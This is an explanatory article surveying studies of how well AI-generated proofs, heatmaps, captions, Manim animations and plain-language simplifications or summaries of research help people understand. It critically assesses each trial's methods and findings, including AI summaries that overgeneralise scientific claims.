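But the Navier–Stokes problem is famous, and most theorems will not attract so many expert readers. Tao notes that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that in many cases no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 further papers at once, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If each needed as much work as Lei and Ren have done, mathematicians could not keep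 up. AI might help write the explanations too, but people would still have to read them to understand the proofs.

A human author can also describe the insights and false starts that led to a proof, and these help others understand it. Tao says that current AI systems are opaque about how they solve problems, especially when the model is proprietary. Mathematicians can reconstruct why OpenAI's vortex works, but they may never learn why the agents tried it.

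### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

AI proofs may also be hard to follow because of the results they build on. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. The *Elements* was presumably in its training data, however.

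Li and colleagues then compared the AI citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of citations two proofs share divided by the number of distinct citations in the two combined. For example, if Heath cites three results and the AI proof cites those three and five others, the similarity is 3/8, or 0.375. The average similarity was about 0.37 between an Opus proof and Heath's, and about 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition.

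The other two models' citations were also closer overall to Opus's than to Heath's, which is more informative than one model resembling itself. About 40 per cent of all AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. When AI proofs cited propositions, they tended to choose ones further back in the chain of results, whereas a human author would cite a recent theorem. Li and colleagues call the AI approach "building from the ground up". The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 words for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable, compared with 314 for Heath.

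Part of the difference in style is how much each author spells out. In about 68 per cent of cases, Opus followed the same path as Heath and differed only in how much detail it cited. It took a different route in about 27 per cent. Fable took a different route in 7 per cent of its proofs, and GPT-6 Astra in 35 per cent. An AI judge made these classifications, and human experts reviewed some of them.

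The finding by Li and colleagues fits Tao's complaint about trivialities, but they did not ask anyone to read the proofs for understanding. A mathematician who knows the recent theorem would probably prefer to see it named, while a beginner who doesn't know it might learn more from the AI version.

### What it takes to understand a proof

In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues published the standard scheme for testing whether readers understand a proof. It can be illustrated with the theorem that *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 is a perfect square for every integer *n*. For example:

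- When *n* = 1, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25 = 5².
- When *n* = 2, 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 121 = 11².

The proof multiplies the outer pair and the inner pair separately. Let *p* be the product of the outer numbers and *q* the product of the inner ones:

*p* = *n*(*n* + 3) = *n*² + 3*n*

*q* = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) = *n*² + 3*n* + 2 = *p* + 2

The whole expression is therefore *p*(*p* + 2) + 1, which is *p*² + 2*p* + 1, or (*p* + 1)². Substituting for *p* gives

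*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 = (*n*² + 3*n* + 1)²

When *n* = 1, *p* is 4 and *q* is 6, and 4 × 6 + 1 is the square of 5, the number between them. When *n* = 2, *p* is 10 and *q* is 12, and 10 × 12 + 1 is the square of 11.

The scheme has seven kinds of question. The first three in this table are about particular parts of a proof, and the other four are about the whole proof. The example questions are illustrations written for this theorem.

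| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What is a perfect square? |
| Logical role of a statement | Why does the proof begin with an arbitrary integer *n*? |
| Justification of a step | Why is *q* equal to *p* + 2? |
| Main idea | How would you summarise the proof in a sentence or two? |
| Structure | What does introducing *p* allow the later steps to do? |
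| Transfer to another problem | What must you add to *n*(*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) to get a perfect square? |
| Use of examples | How does the proof work when *n* = 2? |

A reader could follow every line of the algebra and still be unable to answer the transfer question, because most of the lines are routine. The proof depends on one idea, which is to pair the numbers so that the two products differ by a constant. If the gap between neighbouring numbers is *r* instead of 1, the products differ by 2*r*², and adding *r*⁴ gives a perfect square. The gap in the transfer question is 2, so the answer in the table is 2⁴, or 16. For *n* = 1, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 is 121, which is 11².

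### The Explorable Proofs trial

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test to find out whether Lean could help readers as well as check proofs. Their system displays an ordinary written proof linked to a Lean version. When a reader chooses a number with a slider, each step shows the calculation for that number. Clicking a statement shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it.

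The reader can also choose a number that does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. One of the proofs shows that *x*² − 1 is not prime when *x* > 2 by writing it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) and showing that both factors are greater than 1. If the reader sets *x* to 2, the expression equals 3, which is prime, and the system marks the step that fails, the claim that *x* − 1 is greater than 1.

To build this, Kambhamettu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Lean proof with the same steps as the written proof. The system runs the Lean proof on the chosen number and extracts the value at each step, so Lean computes the values rather than a language model. Another model, GPT-5.1, matched the Lean steps to the written ones and wrote templates that the system fills with these values.

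Sixteen undergraduate computer science students took part, nearly all of whom had completed a course on proofs. Each studied one pair of related theorems with the explorable proofs and another pair with ordinary written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. One pair was about numbers that are not prime and the other about perfect squares, including the theorem above. Half the students used the explorable proofs first. They had 15 minutes for each pair and could paste ready-made prompts into Gemini. Afterwards they answered five questions about each pair from memory and put the scrambled steps of a proof back in order.

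For the first question, students described the proof in their own words. An instructor compared the descriptions two at a time without knowing which tool each student had used. The instructor preferred the description by the student who had used an explorable proof in 77.5 per cent of comparisons for the theorem about primes and 90 per cent for the theorem about squares. A graduate student, who also did not know which tool each student had used, graded the answers to the other four questions from 0 to 3 for correctness.

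| Measure | Explorable proof | Written proof with chatbot | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of comprehension answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 | Yes |
| Answers that referred to specific steps | 38% | 11% | Yes |
| Steps placed in the correct position | 59.0% | 63.9% | No |
| Pairs of steps placed in the correct order | 93.2% | 95.1% | No |
| Students' rating of their own success (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.3 | Yes |

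The explorable proofs seem to have improved students' understanding but not their memory for the order of the steps. One question asked whether the theorem about squares could be generalised. A student with a typical score in the explorable condition explained that changing the spacing changes the constant to be added. A student with a typical score in the chatbot condition also noticed that the paired products differ by a constant, but thought the added number was always 1.

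However, all the students had just read a second theorem in which the spacing was 4 and the added number was 256, or 4⁴, so this was not a pure transfer test. Some other questions were close to what the explorable proofs had displayed. For example, "Why does the theorem not hold for *x* = 2?" is easier to answer for someone who has moved the slider to 2 and seen which step fails. Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test whether students could prove a new theorem or what they remembered weeks later.

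The grading may also have favoured explicit notation. In one comparison, the preferred description included the formulas for *p* and *q*. The other correctly explained in words how to pair the terms, write *q* in terms of *p* and factor the result, but the instructor marked it down as imprecise and said that students need to use mathematical notation. Students who had watched formulas fill with numbers might have written more formulas even if they understood no more. The correctness scores are less open to this objection, but a single grader gave them, and the published checks of agreement between graders cover detail, understanding and clarity but not correctness.

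Thirteen of the 16 students preferred the explorable proofs, but this is weak evidence that they learned more from them. Lara Alcock and Nicola Wilkinson's earlier e-Proofs were videos with annotations linking each statement in a proof to the statements it relied on. Students liked those too, but later research found no measurable improvement in comprehension. One plausible reason for the difference is that e-Proof viewers watched connections someone else had chosen, while readers of an explorable proof could test their own examples. This explanation is uncertain because the two projects used different proofs, students and comparisons.

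It is also unclear how much Lean contributed. Students tried an average of 10.8 numbers in the explorable proofs but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions, and one student never used it. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that trying examples quickly may explain the benefit, and that Lean made this possible. But for proofs this simple, an ordinary program could calculate the values. A fairer test of Lean's contribution would compare the system with a slider that had no formal proof behind it. A group with only the written proof would also be useful, because the trial cannot show whether the chatbot helped or distracted students.

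The system would be harder to apply to research. Even for the short proofs about primes, Kambhamettu and colleagues had to revise the instructions for the Lean proof twice and those for the worked examples three times. For the theorem about squares, the system correctly recovered 19 of 22 links between steps. For another short theorem, that *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8 when *n* is odd, the written proof factorised the expression while the Lean proof substituted 2*k* + 1 for *n*, so the steps no longer matched. The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code have the same problem on a much larger scale, so clicking on a lemma in that paper could take the reader to code that proves something else.

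## Heatmaps, charts and animations

In the trial of explorable proofs, students chose numbers and followed them through a proof. Most pictures that AI systems produce are less interactive. Heatmaps and charts usually explain how a model reached its output, while animations usually explain a theorem or a scientific paper.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution, the approach behind LIME and SHAP, gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. The parts can be pixels, words or moments in a recording. A heatmap shows these scores as colours laid over the input. If a network classifies photographs of moles, for example, the heatmap might be brightest around the mole's edge.

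One of the two main ways to estimate whether a heatmap is faithful to the model is to delete the parts it marks as important. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of melanoma. Researchers grey out the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest scores, and the probability falls to 30 per cent. When they grey out a random 10 per cent instead, it falls only to 85 per cent. The highest-scoring pixels probably contain something the network relies on.

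The second way is to compare the heatmap with a known answer. Researchers create artificial data in which they know which part of each input decides its class, train a network on the data, and measure how much of the heatmap falls on that part.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that these two estimates can disagree about the same heatmap. The result of deletion depends on what replaces the deleted parts. A grey patch may change the output only because it is unusual input for the network. Deletion can also miss a part that matters, because the network may get the same information from elsewhere in the photograph. Comparison with a known answer can go wrong when a network becomes accurate by using a feature that the researchers didn't intend, because a heatmap that faithfully marked this feature would get a low score.

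Two measures of overlap can give different results for the same heatmap. Suppose the heatmap and the true region each cover 30 moments of a recording, and 21 of these are the same. One measure is the fraction of the heatmap that falls inside the true region, which is 21/30, or 70 per cent. Another common measure divides the 21 shared moments by the 39 moments that the two regions cover together, which gives 54 per cent.

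### The experiment by Baer and colleagues

Developers often use such scores to argue that one explanation method is better than another, assuming that people will understand more from a more faithful heatmap. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption by asking 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to look at curves and predict whether an AI system would label each one A or B.

The AI system was simulated, so the researchers knew exactly what decided each label. They made each curve from 200 points that rose and fell at random, then added a 30-point feature, which was either a peak (label A) or a valley (label B). The random part of the curve had bumps of similar size, so the added feature was hard to pick out without the heatmap. The heatmap showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to study the curve.

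Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw heatmaps centred on the true region. The other three saw heatmaps shifted sideways to overlap the true region by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. A heatmap with 70 per cent overlap marked about 21 of the 30 points that mattered and 9 neighbouring points that didn't.

Each participant began with 20 training trials, seeing the AI system's label after each prediction. They then did 20 test trials with heatmaps but no labels. This is a forward simulation test, and guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI system used.

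| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

People who saw heatmaps with 70 or 55 per cent overlap did significantly worse than people who saw heatmaps with 100 per cent overlap. The result for 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive. That group scored 6.6 points lower than the 100 per cent group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

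Accuracy barely fell between 70 and 55 per cent overlap. Baer and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a threshold, somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make little difference. However, the 70 per cent group was already within 4.4 points of guessing, so accuracy could not have fallen much further unless the 55 per cent group had done worse than chance.

The averages also obscure a split between participants. Of the 51 participants who saw perfect heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while others did little better than guessing. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So the less faithful heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI system well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Faithful heatmaps were not enough for everyone, since more than half of the participants who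 saw perfect ones got fewer than 16 right.

### Predicting well and describing the wrong pattern

Some people predicted the AI system's labels accurately but could not say what it was doing. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heatmaps, 12 correctly mentioned peaks and valleys, nine described a different pattern, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. On Hills's account, a person who understands something can explain it in their own words, so judging the other 11 by a forward simulation test alone would credit them with more understanding than they could show. But an abstract curve is hard to describe in a sentence or two, and some of them may have known more than they wrote.

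Conversely, 17 people in the 85 per cent group described the right pattern, but only eight of them got at least 16 trials right. The group's heatmaps were slightly out of place, so people who knew the pattern could not always tell where to look for it.

Perceived understanding was a poor guide to performance. In the 70 per cent group, 40 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI system worked, as did 37 per cent in the 55 per cent group, although both groups' predictions were close to guesses. Among people with perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed. That was also the only group in which all five self-ratings, including ratings of how satisfying and complete the explanations were, correlated noticeably with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups the correlations were mostly near zero. Even with perfect heatmaps, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among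 people who scored below 80 per cent. This last result is uncertain because it comes from only 28 people, but if it holds up, self-ratings are least useful for identifying people whom an explanation hasn't helped.

The study had no control group without heatmaps, so a heatmap with 70 per cent overlap may have been useless, or it may have distracted people from a pattern they could sometimes have found themselves.

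The experiment also tested understanding of a model rather than of nature, since the curves did not represent anything. The simulated system was always right, so a heatmap faithful to it was also right about the task. If a network had learned to recognise melanoma from rulers in the photographs, a faithful heatmap would be wrong about the task because it would mark the rulers.

### Earlier comparisons of heatmaps

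Before this experiment, researchers mostly took heatmaps from several existing methods and checked whether the ones with better faithfulness scores also helped people more. Baer and colleagues describe three such studies, all of which used photographs or other images:

- Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and how well people and an AI system classified images together. Participants often succeeded with poor heatmaps, probably because they could recognise what was in the picture.
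- Colin and colleagues used forward simulation and found no clear link between the scores and people's predictions. On some sets of images, people did worse with the more faithful heatmaps.
- Kares and colleagues compared three methods using faithfulness scores, tests of people's performance and people's own ratings. The three kinds of measure disagreed about which method was best.

These studies don't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the heatmaps they compared also differed in complexity and appearance, and often differed only slightly in faithfulness. A more faithful heatmap might have been harder to read because it was more cluttered, for example. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the heatmap's position, and found that large errors did matter. Their results can't settle whether the smaller differences between real methods matter, because even their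 comparison of 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive.

Other experimenters had deliberately given people wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar effect when people classified architectural styles, and it persisted when they later worked without the AI. These experiments show that bad explanations can do harm, but they measured performance on the task rather than understanding of the model. They also compared only right and wrong explanations, with nothing in between.

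### Conclusions that charts do not support

A chart can be faithful to a model and still leave people with false beliefs about it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three charts about one applicant and answered the same questions about each. No chart contained all the answers, but participants often inferred an answer when the chart didn't provide one.

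| Chart | What it shows | A conclusion it does not support | Participants who drew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score | The sign and size of a fact's contribution show what would happen if its value changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would produce a chosen score | The facts that need to change were the most important for the current score | 7 of 9 |
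| Response curve | How the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same | The shape or steepness of the curve shows how important that fact was for the current score | 9 of 9 |

Suppose a feature attribution chart shows that an applicant's five loans lowered the score. A reader could easily conclude that having more loans would raise it, or that having fewer would. The chart supports neither conclusion, because it shows only the effect of having five loans, not four or six. The response curve shows how the model's score would change with the number of loans.

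The response curve can mislead readers in a different way, because it may be steep at values far from the applicant's own, and steepness there explains little about why this applicant got this score. All nine participants also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to others.

Asking about a chart in an interview may suggest that the chart contains the answer, so the interviews could exaggerate how often people make these mistakes unprompted. But the mistakes were also hard to correct. When Xuan and colleagues showed participants all three charts together, which between them answered every question, people often kept relying on their favourite. One participant used the response curves to work out which facts were important, then took an apparent match with the attribution chart as confirmation that this was a valid way to read the curves. A chatbot that responded to questions by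 showing the appropriate chart did not reliably help either, because it didn't explain what was wrong with the original inference.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot. When a person asks something that the current chart cannot answer, the chatbot explains why not, then provides a chart that can. They tested it online with 316 participants, using attribution charts and response curves. The chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise conclusions that each kind of chart did not support. This suggests that people need to know the limits of a chart as well as its contents, and that adding more charts is a poor substitute for explaining those limits.

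### Captions written by AI

A caption is a simpler way to explain a chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven charts and heatmaps, on subjects including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each of 128 participants saw all seven pictures with and without the explanations, in either order. After each picture, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model worked and one about trusting its prediction.

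With the captions, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven pictures, and people with the least experience of such explanations gained the most.

Nobody took a test, so these gains may or may not reflect better understanding. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many participants felt they understood a system whose behaviour they could barely predict. Truss and colleagues found that nearly all the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. If people only feel that they understand more, captions could increase their trust in a model without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

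Besides explaining how to read the picture, the caption for the circuit board heatmap stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent in an earlier study. This may well have increased trust, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the model works. The caption also warned that the heatmap showed where the model had found an anomaly but not why the anomaly had occurred. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' interviews overlooked this kind of limit, so the captions may have prevented some mistakes that the ratings could not detect.

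### Animations of theorems and papers

AI systems can also make animations that explain science and mathematics. Most of these systems use Manim, a free programming library that Grant Sanderson created for his mathematics YouTube channel, 3Blue1Brown. A language model plans the scenes, the same model or another one writes the code, and Manim turns the code into a video. Because the code specifies every shape and label, the text and formulas are much clearer than in videos made by systems that generate the pixels directly.

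In *TheoremExplainAgent*, Ku, Chong and colleagues (2025) used this approach to explain 240 theorems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. Their best system produced a complete video for 93.8 per cent of the theorems. They also introduced TheoremExplainBench, which scores videos on five qualities. GPT-4o rates the accuracy and logical flow of the narration from a transcript, and the relevance and layout of the pictures from still frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash rates the smoothness of the movement and the consistency of the style.

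To check these LLM judges, Ku and colleagues had 12 science and engineering students rate 40 of the videos. *Manimator* (P, Jain and colleagues, 2025) later used the same five qualities to assess a system that turns research papers or short requests into animations, with scores from LLM judges and volunteer engineering students. The table gives the correlation between judges and students in the first study and the average scores, out of 1, in the second.

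| Quality | Correlation between LLM judges and students, TheoremExplainBench | LLM judges' score, Manimator | Students' score, Manimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and depth | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Visual relevance | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Logical flow | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Layout | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Visual consistency | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The judges and students agreed fairly well about whether the pictures were relevant, but hardly at all about accuracy and logical flow, which probably matter most for an explanation. The students did not agree closely with one another either, so their ratings are an imperfect standard. The judges scored Manimator's layout much higher than the students did. People notice when a label covers part of a diagram, even briefly, but models that look at selected frames can miss it.

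These weaknesses make some of the headline results hard to interpret. Ten videos made by people scored 0.77 overall on TheoremExplainBench, the same as Ku and colleagues' best system. The AI videos may have been as good, but the judges marked the human videos down mainly for logical flow, one of the qualities on which the judges and the students barely agreed.

Ku and colleagues also found that animations can expose errors that text conceals. One example was chain code, which describes the outline of a shape as a series of directions. A written answer showed that the model had got the code wrong, but not how. In the video, arrows pointed the wrong way, which showed that the model had interpreted the directions incorrectly. This is useful to an expert who is checking the model, but a student who didn't already know the method might learn it wrongly.

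### Tests of what viewers learn

Ratings of a video's qualities do not show whether anyone learned from it. *Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) tried to measure learning with TeachQuiz, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the student. The model already has knowledge of most of the topics, so a prompt tells it to treat that knowledge as inaccessible. It takes a quiz before and after seeing the video, and the score is the improvement. However, the prompt does not erase the model's knowledge, so some of the improvement could come from things it had already learned but used only after the video mentioned them.

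*VibeVideoBench* (2026) describes a stricter quiz, in which Gemini 4 Argon had to identify the moment in the video that supported each answer. Only two of the model's 3,425 answers were wrong. Nearly all the lost marks came from questions that the videos did not cover, or from answers whose supporting evidence failed verification. The quiz therefore measured whether the information was in the video, which is necessary for learning but far from sufficient. Developers still rely on such measures. *ManimCode* (2026), for example, reports TeachQuiz scores for its longer videos.

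Chen and colleagues also gave their quiz to five groups of people, each with six middle-school pupils and two undergraduates. The groups watched different kinds of video on 20 topics and answered five questions on each topic.

| Video | Average length | Gemini's TeachQuiz score | People's quiz score | Viewers who finished the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown, made by people | 16.9 minutes | 97.1 | 78.8 | 36.2% |
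| Best Code2Video system | 2.0 minutes | 86.0 | 80.3 | 64.0% |
| Code written by the same model without planning or checking | 0.9 minutes | 40.0 | 56.6 | 15.0% |

The human-made videos were clearly better for Gemini but not for people. The most likely reason is their length, since Gemini can process a whole 17-minute video, while most of the viewers stopped watching before the end. The 1.5-point difference between the first two groups is too small to mean much with eight people in each. The planned AI videos seem to have been better than the unplanned ones. But no group read a text or looked at still pictures, so the study does not show that animation helped.

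Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between how attractive people found the videos and how well they did on the quiz, and conclude that visual appeal improves learning. But the correlation is based on only five kinds of video, one of which consisted of eight-second clips that were ugly and had almost no content. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether making a good explanation prettier would help.

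A larger trial had a clearer result but did not involve generated animations. In *The Reel Deal*, Stavrinou, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 university students to watch either a lecture of 10 to 15 minutes or five or six short clips that GPT-4 had selected from it. Students who watched the clips scored 93.85 per cent on a quiz, compared with 79.72 per cent for the others, and finished it about two minutes sooner. But the quiz had only six questions, and students could return to the video while answering. Answers were easier to find in the clips than in the full lecture, provided GPT-4 had kept the relevant part. The trial supports cutting a lecture down to its main points, at least for a quiz taken immediately afterwards, but it did not include a transfer test.

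Supporters of animation can cite a larger body of research on teaching. Zhang (2025), in *Manim for STEM Education*, cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Sandra Berney and Mireille Bétrancourt as evidence that animations teach better than static pictures. P and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Johanna Schoenherr and others, which found that visualisations help people learn mathematics. Zhang's own evidence is that viewers liked and praised her videos online. As with the e-Proof videos, this is a weak sign of learning.

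The 2016 meta-analysis covers animations that people made before language models could write them. The average advantage of those animations may not extend to AI-generated videos with overlapping labels or mistakes in the mathematics. To find out, researchers would have to give one group an AI-generated animation and another group still pictures with the same content, then test both on new problems. No published trial appears to have done this.

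## Plain-language simplifications of research

Researchers can test a plain-language version of a scientific text by questioning its readers or by comparing it with the original. In large studies published in 2025, Google found that people understood texts slightly better when an AI system had simplified them, and two philosophers of science found that AI summaries often made broader claims than the original papers.

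### Google's simplifier

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, describe a Google system that rewrites a passage in simpler words while trying to keep all its information. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash does the rewriting. To improve the rewrites, they revised its prompt (the written instructions it receives) in an automatic loop:

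1. Gemini 1.5 Flash used the current prompt to simplify a set of practice texts, which averaged 62 words.
2. A second Gemini model rated the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10.
3. A third compared each rewrite with its original and scored its errors.
4. Another Gemini model used the results to revise the prompt.

The third step measured how faithful the rewrite was to the original. The model broke the original into separate claims, matched each one to a passage in the rewrite, and listed any claims in the rewrite that matched nothing in the original. It then gave points for eight kinds of error.

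| Category | Error | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost | A whole claim is missing | 2 |
| Information lost | A claim is less specific | 1 |
| Information lost | A nuance or connotation is missing | 2 |
| Information added | The addition is false | 4 |
| Information added | The addition is off topic | 1 |
| Information distorted | A claim is no longer factual | 4 |
| Information distorted | The meaning has changed significantly | 3 |
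| Information distorted | The meaning has changed slightly | 1 |

The error score was the total points divided by 10, and a prompt's overall score was its average readability minus its average error score. After 824 rounds, the scores had stopped improving. Guidroz and colleagues then chose one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples of good simplifications.

This score resembles the trade-off between faithfulness and brevity, but it weighs faithfulness against readability instead. One extra point of readability offsets ten error points, the total for two invented falsehoods and a missing claim, for example. Guidroz and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement of how serious each error was. Making a claim less specific adds only one error point, although it can turn a finding about some patients into a finding about all patients.

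Gemini models wrote the simplified texts, scored them and revised the prompt. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that LLM judges can favour their own output. A high score from this loop would therefore be weak evidence that the rewrites were good, so it was essential to test them on people.

### The trial

Guidroz and colleagues tested the simplifier on 31 new texts, each about a paragraph long, in six subject areas: biomedical papers, biology, law, finance, literature/philosophy, and aerospace/computer science. They report 4,563 participants, but the numbers in their tables add up to 4,813. Each participant read all the texts in one area they had not studied.

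Within each area, the researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. One group saw the original texts, another saw the simplified texts and a third saw both. These three groups could look at the texts while answering questions. The other three saw the same materials but could not go back to them. Each text came with two five-option multiple-choice questions. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and how easy they found the questions on each text.

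People who could see the text while answering got 48.2 per cent of questions right with the simplified version and 44.3 per cent with the original, a gain of 3.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). When people could not look back at the text, accuracy was up to about 9 points lower, but the gain was still about 4 points. The simplified texts also raised average ratings of confidence by 0.24 and ease by 0.33, on scales from −2 to 2.

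The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. If the groups were about the same size, the average gain outside the biomedical papers was just under 2 points, and there was no gain for biology and literature taken together. The biomedical result is based on five texts and ten questions, so a different selection of papers could have given a much larger or smaller gain.

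The trial has two strengths. Assignment was random, and the researchers wrote the questions from the original texts before seeing the rewrites, so they could not tailor the questions to what the simplifier had kept. This matters because Google was testing its own system. However, Google also chose the texts and did not compare the simplifier with a human editor or another company's model.

Even with the simplified text in view, participants got more than half of the answers wrong, though guessing would have got 20 per cent right. They were earning money on a survey platform and had no particular reason to care about the subject, so some probably rushed. Patients reading about their own disease might gain more from a simplification, or they might work harder at the original and need it less. The texts were also short, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a simplifier can help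 someone follow the argument of a whole paper. The researchers had shortened them after a pilot in which people seemed to be searching longer texts for answers rather than trying to understand them.

### Better scores and changed claims

The question with the largest gain, 38 points, asked what happens to the lungs of a patient with a disease that combines emphysema with pulmonary fibrosis. The correct option was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. The original mentioned "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" and "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", while the rewrite had "damage to the lung tissue" and "widespread scarring". Many readers of the original probably answered incorrectly because they didn't know that fibrosis means scarring. Explaining the word is useful, but a correct answer shows only that the reader could find a stated fact, the first of Gonzalez Barman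 and colleagues' three levels of understanding.

The same rewrite introduced an error. The original called the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the rewrite said it was "becoming more common". Neither of the two questions about this text asked about this change, so a reader could get both right and still believe that more people are falling ill.

Two of the other four biomedical rewrites have similar problems. One original described rapid malaria tests as a "more accessible alternative" to microscopes, and the rewrite called them a "better option". Another original reported a 9 per cent response rate for solid tumours treated with CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. The rewrite gave the therapy "only a 9% success rate overall", although it works much better against some blood cancers. Again, no question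 covered the changed claim.

### Overgeneralisation in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralised claims in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Unlike Google's task, summarising requires leaving things out. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short AI summaries of papers can be harder to read than the original abstracts.

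Suppose a paper reports that "the drug reduced symptoms in these patients", and a summary shortens this to "the drug reduces symptoms". The summary broadens the claim in two ways. It drops the reference to particular patients, which makes the claim a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". It also changes the past tense, which describes what happened in one study, to the present tense, which suggests that the same thing happens in general. A summary could also broaden the claim by turning it into advice, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

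Two researchers coded a text as generalised if any of its conclusions had at least one of these three features, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement was high, at 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

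| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Subtracting the 20 original abstracts gives the increase due to the model. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 per cent, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but this does not prove that they were faithful, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number from 20 to 40.

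Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the whole study, it roughly doubled the odds of such a conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble the way people think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this explanation. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, from 0.7 to zero cut those odds by 76 per cent.

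Human experts did better than the AI systems. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles that specialists wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Press officers and journalists might not do as well as the specialists, because they have more reason to exaggerate.

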